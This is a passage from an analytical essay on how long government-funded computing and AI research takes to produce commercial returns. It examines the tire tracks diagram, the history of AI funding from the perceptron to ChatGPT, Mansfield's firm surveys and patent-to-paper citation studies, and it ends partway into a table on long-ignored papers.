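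**Virtual machines.** A virtual machine is software that behaves like a separate computer. IBM developed the idea in the 1960s so that many people could share one very expensive computer. Interest faded outside large mainframes once small computers became cheap. In the 1990s, researchers at Stanford revived the idea to run several operating systems on one machine, and some of them founded VMware. Cloud computing companies later used virtual machines to divide the computers in their data centres among customers.

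Neither lag is obviously the right one. The 35-year figure includes a long period when few people outside the mainframe business saw a need for the technology. The 2-year figure leaves out IBM's work, which the Stanford researchers knew about and built on.

**Computer graphics.** Sutherland wrote Sketchpad, a program for drawing on a screen with a light pen, during his doctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The 2020 committee traces much of the later work in graphics and user interfaces to it. Catmull worked out ways to display curved and textured surfaces while studying at the University of Utah, where the Defense Department funded a large graphics group. He later co-founded Pixar, which made *Toy Story*, the first feature film animated entirely by computer. Private backers, including Lucasfilm and Steve Jobs, paid for much of the work between his research at Utah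 and the film, while computers were still too slow.

**Web browsers.** Programmers at a federally funded supercomputing centre in Illinois wrote Mosaic, a browser that could display text and pictures together. Several of them joined a new company and released Netscape Navigator the next year, 25 years after the ARPANET began. They could move so fast because physicists had already designed the web and the network it ran on already existed.

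Some theoretical research has also paid off quickly. In 1997, mathematicians and computer scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a method for spreading popular web pages across many computers. By 1999 their company, Akamai, was selling a service based on it.

The lags in the table are long mostly because they are measured to a large market rather than to a first product. Every case reached a first product in less than ten years, even counting from the earlier start date. Telenet sold access to a packet network in 1975, six years after the ARPANET began. IBM released a virtual machine system to its customers in 1972, eight years after it started work. Sutherland's company was selling graphics equipment by about 1969, six years after his thesis. These times are similar to the nine years that Hindsight found for directed research.

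In these cases, most of the decades-long delay came after someone had a product to sell. The 2020 committee gives several reasons for such delays, including that components have to become cheaper and designers have to learn how to make a product that people want. If most of the delay comes after the first product, more money for basic research may do little to shorten it.

### Only the successes are on the chart

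The tire tracks diagram selects on success. It starts with successful industries and has no lines for research that ended without a product. Project Hindsight had the same limitation, and its director admitted that studying only research that people had used risked serious errors of omission.

The National Academies reply that projects that seem to have failed often contribute to later technology. Number theory had no practical use for hundreds of years, but it became a basis for the encryption that protects online payments. The ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer that the Defense Department funded from the mid-1960s, cost about four times the original estimate, and its builders completed only a quarter of the planned machine. Yet it gave researchers early experience with computers that do many calculations at once, as nearly all large computers now do.

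This is partly true, but it makes the claim very hard to test. If any failure might still become a success, no amount of unsuccessful research could count against the argument. A better test would be to list every computing project that an agency funded in, say, 1975 and find out what became of each one, but none of the four editions does this.

Defenders can also point out that the companies in the 2012 diagram had a combined revenue of nearly $500 billion, far more than the government had ever spent on computing research. But revenue is a poor measure of the benefit, because companies must pay their staff and suppliers out of it. The companies also spent a great deal of their own money on development, so not all of the result is due to the research.

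### The authors' interest in the answer

The people who drew the diagram had reasons to want more money for research. Sutherland, who co-chaired the 1995 committee, had earlier run the Defense Department office that funded much of the early work on computing, and his thesis is at the start of the diagram's graphics line. The 2012 edition lists advances to expect "with continued commitment to IT research", and the 2020 committee calls continued investment in academic research imperative.

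Hindsight had a similar problem. It found that about 95% of the new knowledge in the weapons came from work the Defense Department had supported directly or indirectly, although the department and its contractors accounted for a much smaller share of the country's research spending. The department concluded that it needed to keep funding its own research, which may have been correct but was also the conclusion that suited it best.

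The committees' interest in the answer is more likely to have affected which cases they chose and where they started counting than the accuracy of their dates. Anybody can check that the ARPANET started in 1969, and few people know the history of computer graphics better than Sutherland. But the committees' choices can change the lag for the internet from 12 years to 26.

### Companies did much of the research

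Several of the cases began in companies, though the diagram can give the impression that universities have the ideas and companies sell them. IBM came up with relational databases, virtual machines and RISC, a way of designing processors around a small set of simple instructions. The Defense Department then paid for research on RISC at Berkeley and Stanford in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which led to commercial products.

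Practical work often began before the advances it relied on, the reverse of what a pipeline model predicts. For more than 85% of the technology events in Project Hindsight, people working on a practical application had defined the problem beforehand. About 60% of the events behind the Minuteman II missile happened after its development had begun.

The National Academies accept that industry research played a large part, but write that industry alone did not provide the necessary research for any of the examples on the chart. That claim depends on which examples the chart includes. The 2020 committee says that its chart does not cover the research behind improvements in semiconductors, and companies led much of that work. Bell Laboratories invented the transistor, Texas Instruments and Fairchild developed the integrated circuit, and Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor. The government's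 best-known role was as a customer, since the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft used a large share of the early integrated circuits. Adding semiconductors to the chart would make the case for university research look weaker and the case for government purchasing look stronger.

Public funding can matter even when a company has the idea first. The National Academies note that the companies doing the most fundamental research have tended to be large and dominant in their markets. Such a company may be slow to sell something that competes with its existing products, as IBM's slow start with relational databases suggests. When universities work on the same idea openly, other companies can use it. On this view, public funding shortened the lag and brought in competitors.

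Public money also paid to train the people who did the work. The federal government provided about two-thirds of university research funding in computer science and electrical engineering between 1976 and 2009. It supported more than half of the graduate students in computer science departments that award doctorates. These students often took what they knew into industry, as Mosaic's programmers did.

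Case histories can't show what would have happened without government funding. Perhaps companies would have built a commercial internet anyway, a few years later or in a less open form. To find out, one would need to compare research that received public money with similar research that did not.

### Gains that crossed borders

The diagram is even less useful for predicting which country will gain from research. The companies at the ends of its lines are American because the committees wanted to show what American research had done for the American economy. A foreign company that made money from the same research would not appear.

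The United States had to share the gains from the RISC research its government funded. The 2012 edition points out that 6.1 billion of the 8.3 billion microprocessors made in 2010 used a design called ARM, and presents this as a result of that research. But engineers at Acorn, a British computer maker in Cambridge, designed the first version of ARM in the 1980s after reading about the RISC work at Berkeley. American companies such as Apple and Qualcomm have also earned a lot from ARM chips, so the United States did not lose out.

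Tim Berners-Lee invented the web at CERN, a physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund, but American companies came to dominate the business. The United States had a large home market, plenty of venture capital and programmers who already knew the internet.

In 2012, the National Academies repeated a warning from 2009 that the United States risked losing its leadership in information technology "within a generation" unless it renewed its commitment to the field. The tire tracks diagram can't help us judge whether the warning is right, because it has no lines for countries that did a lot of research and gained little, or for countries that did little and gained a lot.

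## Artificial intelligence from the perceptron to the products of the 2020s

Defenders of public research budgets now cite artificial intelligence more than almost any other technology. The Computing Research Association made the boldest version of their claim in the title of a 2023 article about a briefing for Congress, *Recent Advances in AI Only Possible Because of Decades of Federal Investments*.

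Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units. They learn from examples by strengthening or weakening the connections. Researchers have worked on them since the 1940s and have usually recorded who funded the work.

### The perceptron

In *The Perceptron* (1958), Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, described a machine with a grid of light sensors wired at random to a layer of artificial neurons. Each neuron fired if its inputs added up to more than a threshold. Neurons that fired gained influence over the machine's answer, which made the machine more likely to respond the same way to the same pattern. According to the Golden Goose Award, a prize for federally funded research that proved unexpectedly useful, the perceptron took 50 trials to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards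 marked on the right.

The US Office of Naval Research paid for the theory behind the perceptron. It also sponsored the machine, with an Air Force research centre, according to SNAC's *Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, Inc. MARK I Perceptron press conference records, 1960*. CNA (2020), a research organisation that works for the Navy, quotes a *New York Times* report that the Navy expected the perceptron to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself, and be conscious of its existence".

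In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book on what perceptrons with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn. By then most researchers were working on symbolic AI, in which people write rules for the computer to follow. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened 20 years later. The Navy supported neural network research for longer than most funders. Rosenblatt delivered his *Final Summary Report on Contract Nonr 401-40 Cognitive Systems Research Program* to the Navy in March 1971, a few months before he died (Rosenblatt, 1971).

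### Backpropagation

A network with several layers can do much more than Rosenblatt's, but only if there is a way to adjust the connections in the middle. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, measured a network's total error, E, from the squared differences between its outputs and the right answers. They then worked backwards from the last layer to find how much each connection contributed to the error. In the simplest version, the method changes each connection by

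Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w

Here w is the strength of the connection, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error grows as w increases, and ε is a small number that sets the step size. In one test, they trained a network on 100 facts about who was related to whom in two families, and it correctly worked out four more that they had left out of the training.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams thanked the Office of Naval Research and the System Development Foundation for funding their work. In a 1985 report on the same work, they specified that the Navy's share came from its Personnel and Training Research Programs. Rumelhart was a psychologist who wanted to understand how people think. Earlier grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) had supported his models of how people read words, and the private Sloan Foundation had paid for the programme that brought Geoffrey Hinton to San Diego to work with him.

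The System Development Foundation's money came from the taxpayer, although it too looks like a private funder. Stanford University Libraries' *System Development Foundation (Palo Alto, Calif.) Records* explain that it grew out of a non-profit software company that relied for a decade on Air Force contracts it did not have to compete for. When the company became a for-profit business in 1969, the foundation kept most of the shares and agreed to spend the proceeds on research. It sold the company in 1980, which added more than $60 million to its resources, according to Library Systems Newsletter's *Systems Development Foundation expands assets* (1982). The Air Force therefore unknowingly helped to pay for backpropagation through contracts it had awarded about 20 years earlier.

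### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward when they work. The reward may come late. If a chess program is rewarded only for winning, it's hard to tell which of its 40 moves were good. Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton solved this by having the program keep predicting its eventual reward and treat any rise in that prediction as a reward for the latest move.

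Barto and Sutton started working on reinforcement learning at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s, after Harry Klopf, an Air Force scientist, persuaded his employer to fund a project there. The contract ran from September 1977 to August 1980 (Barto and Sutton, 1981). According to *A Rewarding Line of Work* in Communications of the ACM, the pair had no real deliverables beyond a report. Later the NSF supported Barto for decades, while private companies employed Sutton, who spent nine years at the laboratory of GTE, a telephone company. One of the two men told Axios (*Pioneers of reinforcement learning named Turing award winners*, 2025) that he had periods without funding because his topic was out of fashion.

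Advocates tend to shorten this history. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (Taufer, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025) dates Barto and Sutton's foundational work to the 1990s and credits the NSF, leaving out the Air Force. Counting from 1995, the work took 27 years to reach ChatGPT, compared with 45 years counting from the Air Force contract in 1977.

Some sponsors of this research had practical uses in mind, even if the researchers may have been motivated by curiosity. Pyati, in *How Universities Shaped Artificial Intelligence to Support National Defense*, writes for an association of research universities that ideas like these came from curiosity, without any clear military application. But the 1977 contract came partly from the Air Force's Avionics Laboratory, and its stated aim was to find out whether such methods could help machines understand images and speech.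 O'Connor (2022) also found the perceptron in declassified CIA records about recognising features in aerial photographs.

### Speech recognition

The Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, started a programme in 1971 to build a computer that could understand continuous speech. It did so against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee, whose chairman, John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, reportedly said it was impossible. The National Research Council reports that DARPA spent $3 million a year on it for five years. One system from Carnegie Mellon University came close to the targets and may have beaten them, but nobody had agreed in advance on how to run the tests. DARPA ended the programme, and IBM and others carried on without it.

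James and Janet Baker, two students in the Carnegie Mellon group, relied on the probability that one word would follow another and ignored grammar and meaning. They worked at IBM and then at a subsidiary of Exxon, which gave up on speech recognition less than three years after they arrived. In 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. DARPA had returned to the field by 1984 and gave Dragon the first of several contracts in 1986. Dragon launched software for ordinary continuous dictation in 1997, 26 years after the first DARPA programme began.

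This is probably the best case in AI for the claim that research takes 20 to 30 years to pay off, since the same people and method were involved from start to finish. But the Bakers were already selling a dictation program in 1990, though users had to pause between words.

### From Toronto to ChatGPT

Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on American military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is funded by governments and private donors, helped bring him there. In 2004, the institute began a programme on neural networks under his direction, when few other funders were interested. Canada's science funding council also supported his laboratory.

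The field next needed data. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet, a public collection of more than 3 million labelled photographs. NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* correctly credits Li's NSF award, but the ImageNet paper also acknowledges grants from Google and Microsoft.

In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, used backpropagation to train a large network on ImageNet photographs. Their program, AlexNet, had an error rate of about 15% in a contest where the next best entry had about 26%. They ran it on two graphics cards that Nvidia had designed for video games. Google bought their three-person company the following year.

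Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, introduced the transformer in 2017. This type of network learns which earlier words matter most for predicting the next one, and it is well suited to training on many chips at once. Google paid for the work, but the transformer's central mechanism, called attention, came from research done in Montreal three years earlier with support from Canadian public agencies.

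OpenAI, which started with private donations and later took money from Microsoft, released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT combined a transformer with reinforcement learning from people's ratings of its answers. By 2026, OpenAI and its rival Anthropic each had revenue of tens of billions of dollars a year, though both were spending heavily on computing.

### Which lags come to 20 or 30 years

The table gives the number of years from several possible starting points to several possible outcomes. A dash means the outcome came before the starting point or didn't depend on it.

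| Starting point | Main funders | First big neural network product (1992) | AlexNet (2012) | ChatGPT (2022) | AI revenue in the tens of billions (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron (1958) | US Navy | 34 | 54 | 64 | 68 |
| Reinforcement learning project (1977) | US Air Force, then NSF | – | – | 45 | 49 |
| Backpropagation (1986) | US Navy, System Development Foundation | 6 | 26 | 36 | 40 |
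| Canadian programme (2004) | Canadian governments and donors | – | 8 | 18 | 22 |
| ImageNet (2009) | NSF, Google, Microsoft | – | 3 | 13 | 17 |
| AlexNet (2012) | Canadian public funders | – | – | 10 | 14 |
| Transformer (2017) | Google | – | – | 5 | 9 |

Only two of the 20 lags fall between 20 and 30 years. One runs from backpropagation to AlexNet, a research result that was not for sale. The other runs from the Canadian programme to the revenue of 2026. Getting the familiar figure requires starting with the neural network revival of the 1980s, as Aiken and colleagues roughly do, and stopping when the technology first works well. Starting with the perceptron makes the lag more than twice as long. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, an essay on why forecasts go wrong, the roboticist Brooks calls large language models "sixty years in the research making".

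Falcon, the 1992 product, used neural networks to detect credit card fraud. Its maker, HNC, was founded in 1986, the year of the backpropagation paper. Mind Matters' *The Man Behind the First Billion-Dollar AI Business* (2024) calls HNC the first AI company worth a billion dollars. So backpropagation had a profitable use within six years. As with the internet and computer graphics, most of the delay came between the first product and the huge market.

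### What the field was waiting for

The 64 years from the perceptron to ChatGPT fall into three periods. For the first 28, until 1986, researchers lacked a practical way to train networks with several layers, and for much of that time few were looking for one. For the next 26, until 2012, they had a method, but it didn't work well enough on hard problems. Over the last 10, researchers made networks much larger, mostly with company money.

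Hinton has said of the middle period that "we thought it would solve everything". According to the Golden Goose Award account, slow computers and small data sets held the work back. AlexNet took about six days to train. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubled 13 times between 1986 and 2012, a factor of about 8,000. As a rough estimate, training AlexNet on the same budget in 1986 would have taken around 130 years.

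A larger grant would have helped less than one might think. If computing power doubles every two years, a laboratory with m times as much money can do a given calculation earlier by

years saved = 2 × log₂(m)

Increasing the budget tenfold saves less than seven years, and increasing it a hundredfold saves about 13. Hinton would have needed 8,000 times the budget to train AlexNet in 1986 as fast as it was trained in 2012.

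Data was just as scarce in 1986. AlexNet learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs, 12,000 times as many examples as the network that learned about the two families. Li's team got these photographs from the web and paid people online to label them, neither of which was possible in 1986.

### What private laboratories supplied

AI research began with private money. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories wrote two early papers on computer chess in 1950, and helped John McCarthy win a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation for the 1956 summer workshop that gave AI its name. IBM sent researchers to the workshop but soon lost interest, and an internal report in about 1960 argued against broad support for AI. DARPA took over in 1962 and, according to the National Research Council, provided most of the country's support for AI research into the 1990s.

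Companies also did much of the work on neural networks in the lean years. NSF says that researchers it funded got networks to recognise handwritten numbers in the 1980s. It may mean particular people, but the best-known work was by Yann LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories, published in 1989, which used handwritten postcodes from the US Postal Service. By the late 1990s, banks were using a later version to read cheques. AlexNet used the same basic design.

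AI budgets contributed even less to graphics chips. Nvidia made the chips for video games, and the people who played them paid for decades of improvement. In 2007 the company released software that let scientists use the chips for general calculations. Ian Buck, who led that work, had developed the approach as a doctoral student at Stanford with support from the Defense Department. But a forecaster who added up AI research grants would have missed the games market.

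Since 2012, private money has dominated frontier AI. OpenAI reportedly spent more than $100 million developing GPT-4, released in 2023. After adjusting for inflation, that is more than half what US agencies spent on basic AI research in 1985. The National Academies accept that some research now prospers only with industry's help, because universities don't have the data.

Public agencies also supplied a way to compare systems. From the 1980s, DARPA and the government's standards laboratory held annual tests of speech systems from universities and companies, using the same tasks for all of them. The best techniques spread quickly, although critics thought the tests narrowed research. ImageNet's contest worked in a similar way. Koch and Peterson (2024) argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* that such benchmarking prepared the way for deep learning but also left the field too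 dependent on one approach.

### Would AI have arrived later without public grants?

Companies were unreliable funders of long-term AI research. IBM lost interest in AI after a few years, and Exxon dropped speech recognition even sooner. Neither would probably have paid two young researchers to explore reinforcement learning without a product in view. Governments lost patience too, as DARPA did with speech recognition in the 1970s, when IBM continued working on it. The field seems to have survived because its funders rarely all quit at the same time.

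No single grant looks essential. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that David Parker and LeCun had independently discovered variants of backpropagation, and LeCun was working in France. If the Navy had not funded Rumelhart, someone else would probably have popularized the method within a few years.

Some of the early research may have come so early that even a longer delay would have mattered little. If slow computers and scarce data held neural networks back, researchers could have discovered backpropagation as late as 1996 and still had 16 years to spare before 2012.

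One weakness in the argument is that ideas are of little use without people who know how to apply them. Hinton's students could exploit graphics chips and ImageNet so quickly because his group had spent years learning how to train networks that others had given up on. If the Canadian programme and its predecessors hadn't kept such groups going, companies would have had the chips and the photographs but hardly anyone who knew how to use them. This is the best reason to think that modern AI would have arrived later without public grants, perhaps by several years, though nobody can estimate the delay reliably.

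So the Computing Research Association's phrase "only possible" is too strong. Fortune (2025) published a more modest claim, that generative AI "sprouted from" university research funded by the NSF. That still gives one agency too much credit, because the Navy and the Air Force paid for important early steps, and Canada paid for research when other funding was hardest to find.

### The Lighthill report

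Much of the public money for AI went to work that disappointed its sponsors. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of the field it had commissioned from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI. He divided AI into practical automation, computer models of the brain, and an attempt to bridge the two by building robots and general problem-solvers. He thought the first two had a future within their own disciplines. He argued that the third had achieved very little, partly because the number of possibilities a program had to search grew explosively as problems became more realistic.

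British funders cut back sharply, and only a few universities kept substantial AI groups. The effect in the United States is less clear. The National Research Council cites a historian who thought the report helped move DARPA's money out of robotics and towards military missions, but also an American researcher who said "it didn't affect this country". DARPA was already under pressure, because Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to support only research with an obvious military use.

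Lighthill's reputation for getting AI wrong is a little unfair. Backpropagation became famous through psychologists who were modelling the mind, which was close to the part of the field he had approved of. The cuts still hurt Britain. Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh when the report came out and couldn't find the job he wanted in Britain afterwards, so the United States and Canada got most of the benefit of his training.

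### Expert systems

An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. In 1965, Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford began building the first well-known one, which worked out the structure of chemical compounds. NASA and later DARPA funded it. A successor, MYCIN, helped doctors diagnose blood infections, and by the early 1980s companies were buying software based on MYCIN.

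In 1985 an office that advised Congress described expert systems as "the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research". That timing fit the theory that research takes 20 to 30 years to pay off. But the programs were brittle, meaning that a small change in knowledge or practice could make their rules useless. Their market was also small, at about $250 million a year in North America in the late 1990s, even though they made up some 70% of all commercial AI.

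### Two expensive programmes

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982. It planned to overtake American computer makers within ten years by building machines that could reason logically from large stores of knowledge and talk with their users. The government spent about $400 million. Researchers built the machines, and many Japanese engineers gained experience with parallel computing. But ordinary computers had become faster and cheaper, and few customers wanted specialized ones. When the project ended in 1992, the ministry offered its software to anyone for free.

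The project alarmed other governments. Britain reversed course and launched a large computing programme in 1983. The same year, DARPA announced its Strategic Computing Initiative, with a planned budget of $1 billion over ten years. The agency promised a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. About 60% of the money was for industry.

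Total federal spending on AI research, including the initiative, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Investors followed, and several start-ups sold expensive computers built to run LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Cheaper general-purpose workstations soon put the start-ups out of business, much as they undercut the Japanese machines. The initiative's contractors had trouble meeting their milestones, and the government's interest shifted to other uses of fast computers, such as modelling the weather.

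The initiative had some useful results. It paid for the speech research that helped Dragon, and the military used an AI planning program to move troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. A former DARPA director, who was not a neutral judge, reportedly said that this program alone had justified everything the agency had ever spent on AI. But better military logistics was a small part of what DARPA had promised.

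### A forecaster in 1985

An analyst trying to predict the future of AI from research budgets in 1985 would have found $157 million of federal money in the United States, 71% of it from DARPA, and major programmes in Japan and Britain. All three countries were spending heavily on expert systems and logical reasoning. Their agreement was weaker evidence than it would have seemed, because the United States and Britain were partly reacting to Japan.

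She would almost certainly have picked the wrong method. Backpropagation received little funding, and she might not have found that funding under AI, because it came from a Navy programme on personnel and training and from a foundation with an interest in computer music. Its importance was slow to be recognised even in hindsight. In 1999, halfway between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet, the National Research Council published a chapter on the history of AI funding that mentioned neither backpropagation nor the perceptron.

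Her choice of country would have depended on the evidence she used. Total American spending pointed to the United States, which was right. Japan's ambitious plan pointed to Japan, and patents did too, to some extent. Seven of the 20 companies with the most American AI patents between 1976 and 1997 were Japanese, and they held 38% of the group's total. IBM came first and Hitachi second. None of the 20 is a leading developer of AI models today, and Google and OpenAI didn't exist in 1985. She could also easily have left out Canada, which did so much to sustain research on neural networks.

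She would have needed luck to get the timing right. The Japanese and American programmes both had ten-year plans, which suggested results by the mid-1990s. If she had instead added 20 to 30 years to 1985, she would have predicted a breakthrough between 2005 and 2015, and AlexNet came in 2012. But a colleague using the same rule in 1962, when DARPA began to fund AI on a large scale, would have predicted a breakthrough between 1982 and 1992, when expert systems boomed and then collapsed.

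Taufer and colleagues write that it is impossible to predict where the next great AI breakthrough will come from, and conclude that the government should fund a wide range of research. The history of AI supports both points. It also means that the size of a country's AI budget is a poor guide to whether the money is going to the right idea. In 1985, a better sign would have been whether the country still supported a few researchers working on neural networks, which were then out of favor.

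## Surveys of firms and citations from patents to papers

Researchers need data on large numbers of ordinary products and papers to estimate how long research usually takes to pay off, because histories of famous technologies can't show what is typical. Some have asked companies which of their products depended on university research. Others have used computers to follow the references in patents back to scientific papers.

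### Mansfield's surveys

In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), the economist Edwin Mansfield studied 76 large American companies in seven industries, which he picked at random from a list of major firms. He asked their top research executives about the new products and processes the companies had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The executives estimated how many of these would have come at least a year later, or not at all, without university research from the previous 15 years.

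They estimated that 11% of new products and 9% of new processes depended on the research in this way. The research helped very substantially with another 8% of products and 6% of processes, but the companies could have developed these without it at greater cost.

For innovations that depended on the research, Mansfield also asked how many years had passed between the academic finding and the first commercial use.

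| Industry | New products that depended on recent academic research | Average lag from finding to first commercial use (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 27% | 8.8 |
| Instruments | 16% | 4.2 |
| Metals | 13% | 9.8 |
| Information processing | 11% | 7.0 |
| Electrical equipment | 6% | 5.3 |
| Chemicals | 4% | 6.8 |
| Oil | 1% | No reliable figure |
| Average | 11% | 7.0 |

The lag for information processing is far shorter than the 20 to 30 years that Aiken and colleagues say computing research takes to have its greatest impact. It is also one of the more reliable figures in the table, since it comes from 25 of the 76 companies, while the figure for metals comes from only six.

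Larger companies were slower. Mansfield estimated statistically that a company outside the metals industry took about six years if it had $1 billion in sales and nine and a half if it had $10 billion. He surveyed only major firms, so his results exclude the small companies that researchers start to sell their own discoveries, and those companies may well be faster.

Mansfield later repeated the survey with 77 companies for 1986 to 1994, replacing oil with machinery. His update, also titled *Academic research and industrial innovation* (Mansfield, 1998), calls the overall results "very similar". AcaWiki's summary of the update puts more weight on the changes, which were a higher share of innovations and a shorter lag.

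Martin and Tang (2007) report in *The benefits from publicly funded research* that a much larger survey of German firms confirmed Mansfield's results. They also caution that in all such surveys, research managers may be biased or may not know where an idea came from. A manager could easily overlook science that the company's engineers learned as students.

### What the 15-year window leaves out

Mansfield's survey question excluded lags longer than 15 years. If the true lags were spread evenly between 0 and 40 years, a survey with his 15-year limit would find an average of 7.5 years, close to the 7.0 he reported. We therefore can't infer from his average how common longer lags are. Mansfield knew that some people, particularly in the drug industry, thought 15 years was too short, but he chose it to keep his estimate of the benefits conservative.

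He took some comfort from an earlier study by Gellman, which had no such limit and found an average of 7.2 years for innovations from 1953 to 1973. But that study offers limited reassurance because its data covered inventions conceived at universities, and an invention is already closer to a product than most research findings are.

Mansfield's choice of starting date also shortened the measured lag. When a product needed several academic findings, he counted from the last one. Insulin from bacteria came 27 years after Sanger's result, but only about nine years after biologists first used bacteria to copy genes from other species. Under Mansfield's rule, the lag would be nine years at most, and Sanger's result would be too old to count as recent research.

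Mansfield counted this way because he wanted to know what the latest research would bring, since an official setting next year's budget can't change what earlier governments spent. Mansfield's lag is reasonable for that purpose, but much less useful for judging how far back the research behind a country's present success goes.

### The return on academic research

Mansfield used the seven-year lag to estimate what academic research is worth. He assumed that a year's research brings no benefit until year 7 and then a constant benefit for eight years, after which companies would have got the same findings some other way. The rate of return is the value of i that solves

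C = X/(1 + i)^7 + X/(1 + i)^8 + … + X/(1 + i)^14

Here C is the cost of one year's research and X is the yearly benefit. Mansfield estimated a return of 28%, which implies that each dollar of research brings about $1.43 a year for eight years. If the same benefits began in year 20 instead of year 7, the return would fall to about 11%, and the research would still be worth paying for at a discount rate of 7%.

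The 28% is a worldwide return. Companies everywhere use foreign research, so Mansfield compared worldwide benefits with academic research spending in the OECD countries and the Soviet Union. He had benefit figures only for American firms and doubled them to account for firms elsewhere. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit goes to any one country.

### From patents back to papers

An invention has to be new to qualify for a patent, so patents list earlier work. Most of the references are to other patents, but some are to scientific papers. A computer can match the cited papers with a database of publications and calculate the time between a paper and the patent application that cites it.

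In a 2017 article in *Science*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University traced citations from patents to papers, using data on nearly 5 million American patents and 32 million papers. They also followed indirect links. If a patent cites a paper, that paper is at a distance of one. If that paper cites an older one, the older paper is at a distance of two, and so on.

The university's business magazine gives the example of a microbe from Yellowstone National Park, in Kellogg Insight's *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017). A simplified chain looks like this:

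- **1969:** Two biologists describe a microbe that lives in Yellowstone's hot springs.
- **1976:** Researchers in Cincinnati, building on that work, isolate an enzyme from the microbe that copies DNA and survives high temperatures.
- **1987:** Cetus, a Californian company, applies for a patent on a purified form of the enzyme and cites the 1976 paper.

The patent application came 11 years after the enzyme was described and 18 years after the microbe was. The enzyme made it practical to copy tiny traces of DNA, as crime laboratories and medical tests now do. Kellogg Insight credits it with spawning the modern biotech industry. That is an exaggeration, because companies were already selling insulin made by bacteria when the patent application was filed.

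Papers that a patent cited directly had come out, on average, about 6.7 years before the patent application. The lag grew with the number of citation links between paper and patent, to about 20 years or more for papers several links away. Jones concluded that scientific discoveries pay off within a couple of decades. That goes a little too far, because an inventor who has just applied for a patent may not have earned anything from it yet.

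Ahmadpoor and Jones could connect 61% of patents to at least one paper through chains of citations. Of the papers that had been cited at least once, they could connect 80% to a later patent. These shares are high partly because the number of connected papers grows so quickly with each citation step. If a patent cites two papers and every paper cites 30 others, then, ignoring overlaps, the patent has 60 papers at a distance of two, 1,800 at three and 54,000 at four. Many of the 54,000 probably contributed nothing to the invention.

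The direct links are better evidence, but only about 10% of papers had one. Patents were most likely to cite papers in fields such as nanotechnology and computer science, and least likely to cite pure mathematics. Researchers at universities and other non-profit institutions wrote nearly 80% of the papers that patents cited directly, and companies owned most of the patents. This supports the usual account that public research contributes to private invention, at least for inventions that companies patent.

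### The European figure of 3.7 years

The European Research Council, which funds basic research for the European Union, commissioned a similar study of its own grants. In *Assessing the Influence of ERC-funded Research on Patented Inventions*, Munari, Righi and colleagues (2022) examined 6,671 projects that began between 2008 and 2016. They identified about 173,000 papers from these projects through grantees' reports and the papers' acknowledgements. They then searched a worldwide patent database for references that matched the papers by title, first author or digital identifier, and checked doubtful matches by hand.

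About 45% of the projects had produced a paper that a patent application cited. The average lag from paper to application was 3.69 years. Munari and colleagues also give 3.07 years for what seems to be the same interval, without explaining the difference.

Science|Business soon used the higher number in a headline, *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (2023). But patents had cited only 7% of the papers, and the average leaves out the rest. Some of those will never lead to a patent, and others hadn't yet had time to.

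Truncation is a serious problem here. The patent data ended in autumn 2021, and patent offices usually keep applications secret for 18 months, so the database was nearly complete only up to about spring 2020. The average paper came out 3.7 years after its project began. A typical paper therefore had about eight years to pick up a recorded citation if its project began in 2008, about four if it began in 2012, and hardly any if it began in 2016. The share of projects with a patent citation fell accordingly, from 58% for 2008 to 51% for 2012 and 26% for 2016.

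The average lag from project start to patent application, only 5.56 years, is another clue. If the lag from paper to application was 3.69 years, the papers cited in patents must have come out about two years into their projects, much earlier than the average paper. Early papers had the most time to collect citations. Ahmadpoor and Jones used papers going back to 1945 and patents up to 2015, so they could find many slow cases that the European study could not. The longer period probably explains much of the gap between the European study's 3.7 years and their 6.7, though the two studies also covered different fields and patent offices.

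A smaller bias works in the opposite direction. Grantees reported 1,550 patent applications of their own, and only 22% cited papers from the same project. Munari and colleagues think that many teams applied for a patent before publishing, because publishing first can make an invention unpatentable. A study that measures the time from a paper to a patent that cites it misses these cases, which are some of the fastest.

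### Papers that nobody noticed at first

Companies usually hear about research quickly. Adams, Clemmons and Stephan (2006) measured how long papers took to be cited by other researchers, and found that the most common lag between universities and firms was about three years. The average would be longer, since a few citations come very late. Still, when research takes decades to pay off, companies' not knowing about it probably explains only a small part of the delay.

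There are exceptions. To find them, van Raan searched for papers from 1980 to 1994 that other researchers had cited at most once a year on average for ten years, then at least five times a year for the next ten (*Sleeping Beauties Cited in Patents*, 2016).

| Field | Long-ignored papers | Share that patents cited | Average lag from paper to first patent citation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
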